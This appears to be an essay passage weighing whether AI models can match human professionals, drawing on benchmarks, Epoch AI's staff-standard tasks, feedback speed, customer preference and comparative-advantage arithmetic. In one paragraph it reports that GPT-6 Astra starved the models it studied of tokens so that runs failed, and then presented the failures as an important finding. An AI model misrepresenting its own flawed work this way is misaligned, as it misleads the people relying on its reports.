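OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of professions. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, and other professionals in the same fields compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. That gain doesn't show how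 either model compares with a professional, and outsiders can't run the test.

The same article describes a test of financial analysis in which the model must choose figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with that record is useful to an analyst, but the analyst still has to check every figure.

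None of these tests requires much inside knowledge, because the brief and the files contain most of what the worker needs. Epoch AI came closer to testing such knowledge by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the work by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

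Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and still none met the standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making these charts in its own work.

Mistakes at this level are often misunderstandings of what somebody wants. Zvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted. Mollick had a similar experience when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model made each correction in minutes,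 but it detected none of these problems itself.

Much of an insider's advantage comes from access to information rather than ability. An employee has read years of emails and sat through the meetings, but a company could give a model the emails and record the meetings, so that part of the advantage looks temporary. It is unclear whether machines will learn to judge what people want when nobody has written it down. Even if they don't, one person with good judgement may be able to correct the work of many machines.

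### Slow or unclear feedback

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics, weather forecasting and some financial markets. Feedback is slower in curing cancer, because it takes years to see how living bodies respond to a treatment. More intelligence might help researchers choose better treatments to test, but they would still have to wait for the results.

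Mukunda compares this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The physicists were essential, but more of them would not have sped up uranium production.

This is a good reason to expect cures to arrive more slowly than proofs. It is a much weaker reason to expect doctors to stay ahead of machines, because doctors have to wait for the same results. Suppose that it takes five years to learn whether a treatment has worked:

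1. A doctor who gives it to 50 patients a year for 40 years can see at most 2,000 outcomes.
2. A system that follows the patients of 1,000 such doctors receives 50,000 outcomes a year, once the first five years have passed.
3. From then on, it gets more results in a month than the doctor gets in a career.

Doctors also learn from published trials, which a machine can read too. But the machine's advantage depends on hospitals recording what matters and sharing their records, which they may be slow to do.

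In management, results are often unclear as well as slow. If a company reorganises and its profits rise, nobody can rerun the year without the reorganisation to see what difference it made. More cases would help a machine less here, because each company's circumstances differ. But the same problem limits what managers can learn from their own careers.

Slow feedback also makes it hard to tell whether machines have caught up. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It then planned a service to tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before bidding opened. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of his MBA students. The model estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success, and Mollick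 stopped the experiment before the business could start trading.

One business would have proved little in any case. If the true success rate were 30%, researchers would need to launch about 100 businesses and wait a year to measure it to within 9 percentage points.

Slow feedback seems likely to keep limiting how fast anyone can make progress. The advantage it gives people looks temporary in medicine, where machines can learn from far more cases than any doctor. It is unclear whether the advantage will last in management, where it might take years to show that a machine was already better than most managers.

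### Work that people want a person to do

Customers sometimes pay partly for the person who does the work. Audiences follow Magnus Carlsen's games even though a program on a phone plays better chess. A patient may want to hear bad news from another human being, and a couple may want a friend to conduct their wedding. Greater skill doesn't help a machine in these cases, so people could keep this advantage however much the technology improves.

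This advantage doesn't come from greater ability, though. If a job requires the worker to be human, no machine can do it, however intelligent, so a test of human-level general intelligence can't sensibly include such jobs.

How much work this protects depends on what customers want. Mordecki recalls that before printing, scribes copied books by hand and were very learned for their time. Their trade had begun to disappear within a few decades of Gutenberg's press. Some readers may have preferred a handwritten book, but most wanted the text. Mordecki thinks chess lost its standing as one of humanity's great intellectual activities after Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But people still play and watch it because they want a contest between people.

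People may or may not keep a lasting place in mathematics. Mordecki thinks mathematicians' main role is to understand a body of knowledge, enlarge it and pass it on, and that nobody can understand mathematics deeply without doing research. If he is right, a society that wants some of its members to understand mathematics would need human mathematicians even if machines proved every new theorem. He admits that employers, not mathematicians, will decide whether that is reason enough to pay people to do mathematics.

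The preference for a person looks lasting, but we don't know how much work it protects. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure this, because it leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. Preferences may also change as people grow up with machines, or as human service becomes much more expensive than machine service.

### The ceiling on everyday tasks

AI Impacts points out that machines can improve only on speed and cost in everyday tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as writing down a phone number. Those gains can still matter more than quality. Suppose the best lunch on a menu is worth $10 to someone, and the lunch they choose is worth $9.80 on average. A perfect machine could improve the choice by only 20 cents. But if the person's time is worth $24 an hour and choosing takes five minutes, a machine that chooses instantly saves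 $2 of their time, ten times as much.

A ceiling on performance in such tasks stops machines from getting far ahead of people, but it doesn't stop them from catching up. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, always draw, even if one is a machine. People would keep a lead only if something held machines below a standard that people reach. Human-level general intelligence requires a machine only to do tasks at least as well as people, so a tie is enough to meet the definition.

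The writer Kevin Kelly has suggested a much more general limit on intelligence, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at or near it. Erik Hoel argues that improving one mental ability tends to impair another, so a mind that is good at many things can't become much better at all of them at once.

The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that many of the brain's limits come from biology. Energy and head size constrain it, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. Evolution also selected for getting on with other people, which sometimes made our reasoning worse. People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, the opposite of what we would expect if Hoel's trade-offs were strict. The essay allows that a machine might never do human-style thinking as efficiently as a brain, but argues that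 it can get the same things done in other ways.

This is a convincing argument against a general ceiling at the human level, though it doesn't show how far above that level a machine could go. Some tasks, such as recording a phone number, will always have that ceiling, but it never gave people an advantage.

### Being better at a task and being worth employing

A machine can do a task better than a person and still not be worth using, or do it worse and be a bargain. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough illustration. Suppose that every attempt costs the full $150 allowed for Fable 5, and that the client can spot the successes at no cost:

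1. At a success rate of 15.8%, the machine costs 150 / 0.158, or about $950, for each acceptable project.
2. At 41.3%, it costs about $363.
3. Professionals charged about $630 on average, so the machine would have gone from dearer than a professional to cheaper between July and November.

The real difference in cost is smaller, because the projects that machines complete may be cheaper than average, somebody has to check the work, and Fable 5.2 may have had a different budget. Still, a machine that fails more often than it succeeds can be cheaper than a person.

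Economists have an argument that works in people's favour even if machines are better at everything. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, sets the growth of AI's capabilities against the growth of human comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in the task that he or she gives up least to do, whether or not somebody else does it better. Suppose that a company has two kinds of work:

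| | Reports written in an hour | Customer problems solved in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is better at both. But for each customer problem it solves, it gives up the chance to write five reports, while a person gives up only half a report. Suppose that each day the company has 10 hours of machine time, 10 hours of staff time and 20 customer problems:

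1. If the machine does everything, the problems take it five hours. In the other five, it writes 100 reports.
2. If people solve the problems, that takes all 10 hours of their time. The machine is free to write reports for 10 hours and produces 200.
3. Employing people therefore gives the company 100 more reports a day.

People stay useful here because machine time is scarce. An hour of a person's work on customer problems saves half an hour of machine time, so it is never worth more to the company than that half hour costs. An hour of writing reports saves only three minutes of machine time.

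| Price of an hour of machine time | Most that an hour of customer work is worth | Most that an hour of report writing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $5 |
| $15 | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The person's skill and comparative advantage are the same in all three rows, and only the price of machine time changes. If the person needs $15 an hour to live on, the job disappears once machine time costs less than $30.

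Current prices are already in this range. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 in an hour, which costs $7.20. If it also reads a million tokens in that hour, the total is about $15. The productivity figures in the example are invented, so this doesn't show what anyone's work is worth, only that machine time is not expensive compared with wages in rich countries.

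Wages could stay up if demand for machines grows faster than companies can build chips and power stations, which would keep machine time expensive. If machines do become cheap, even a lower wage might buy more, because many goods would be cheaper too, though it probably wouldn't buy more land or housing. The limit on wages applies only to work that machines can do. Pay could even rise for work where customers insist on a person or machines still fail, because machines would produce more of everything else and people would have more to spend on what remained scarce.

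The evidence from labour markets is still early. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. This is consistent with people moving to work that machines don't do, but larger budgets for some freelancers don't show what happened to those who lost work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds that employment trends across occupations are correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to help people do them. As of May 2026, seven of its 12 indicators of economic transformation showed no evidence that a transformation was happening.

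People will probably keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, since they will always give up less to do some tasks than others. But the wages this advantage supports seem temporary if machine time keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful.
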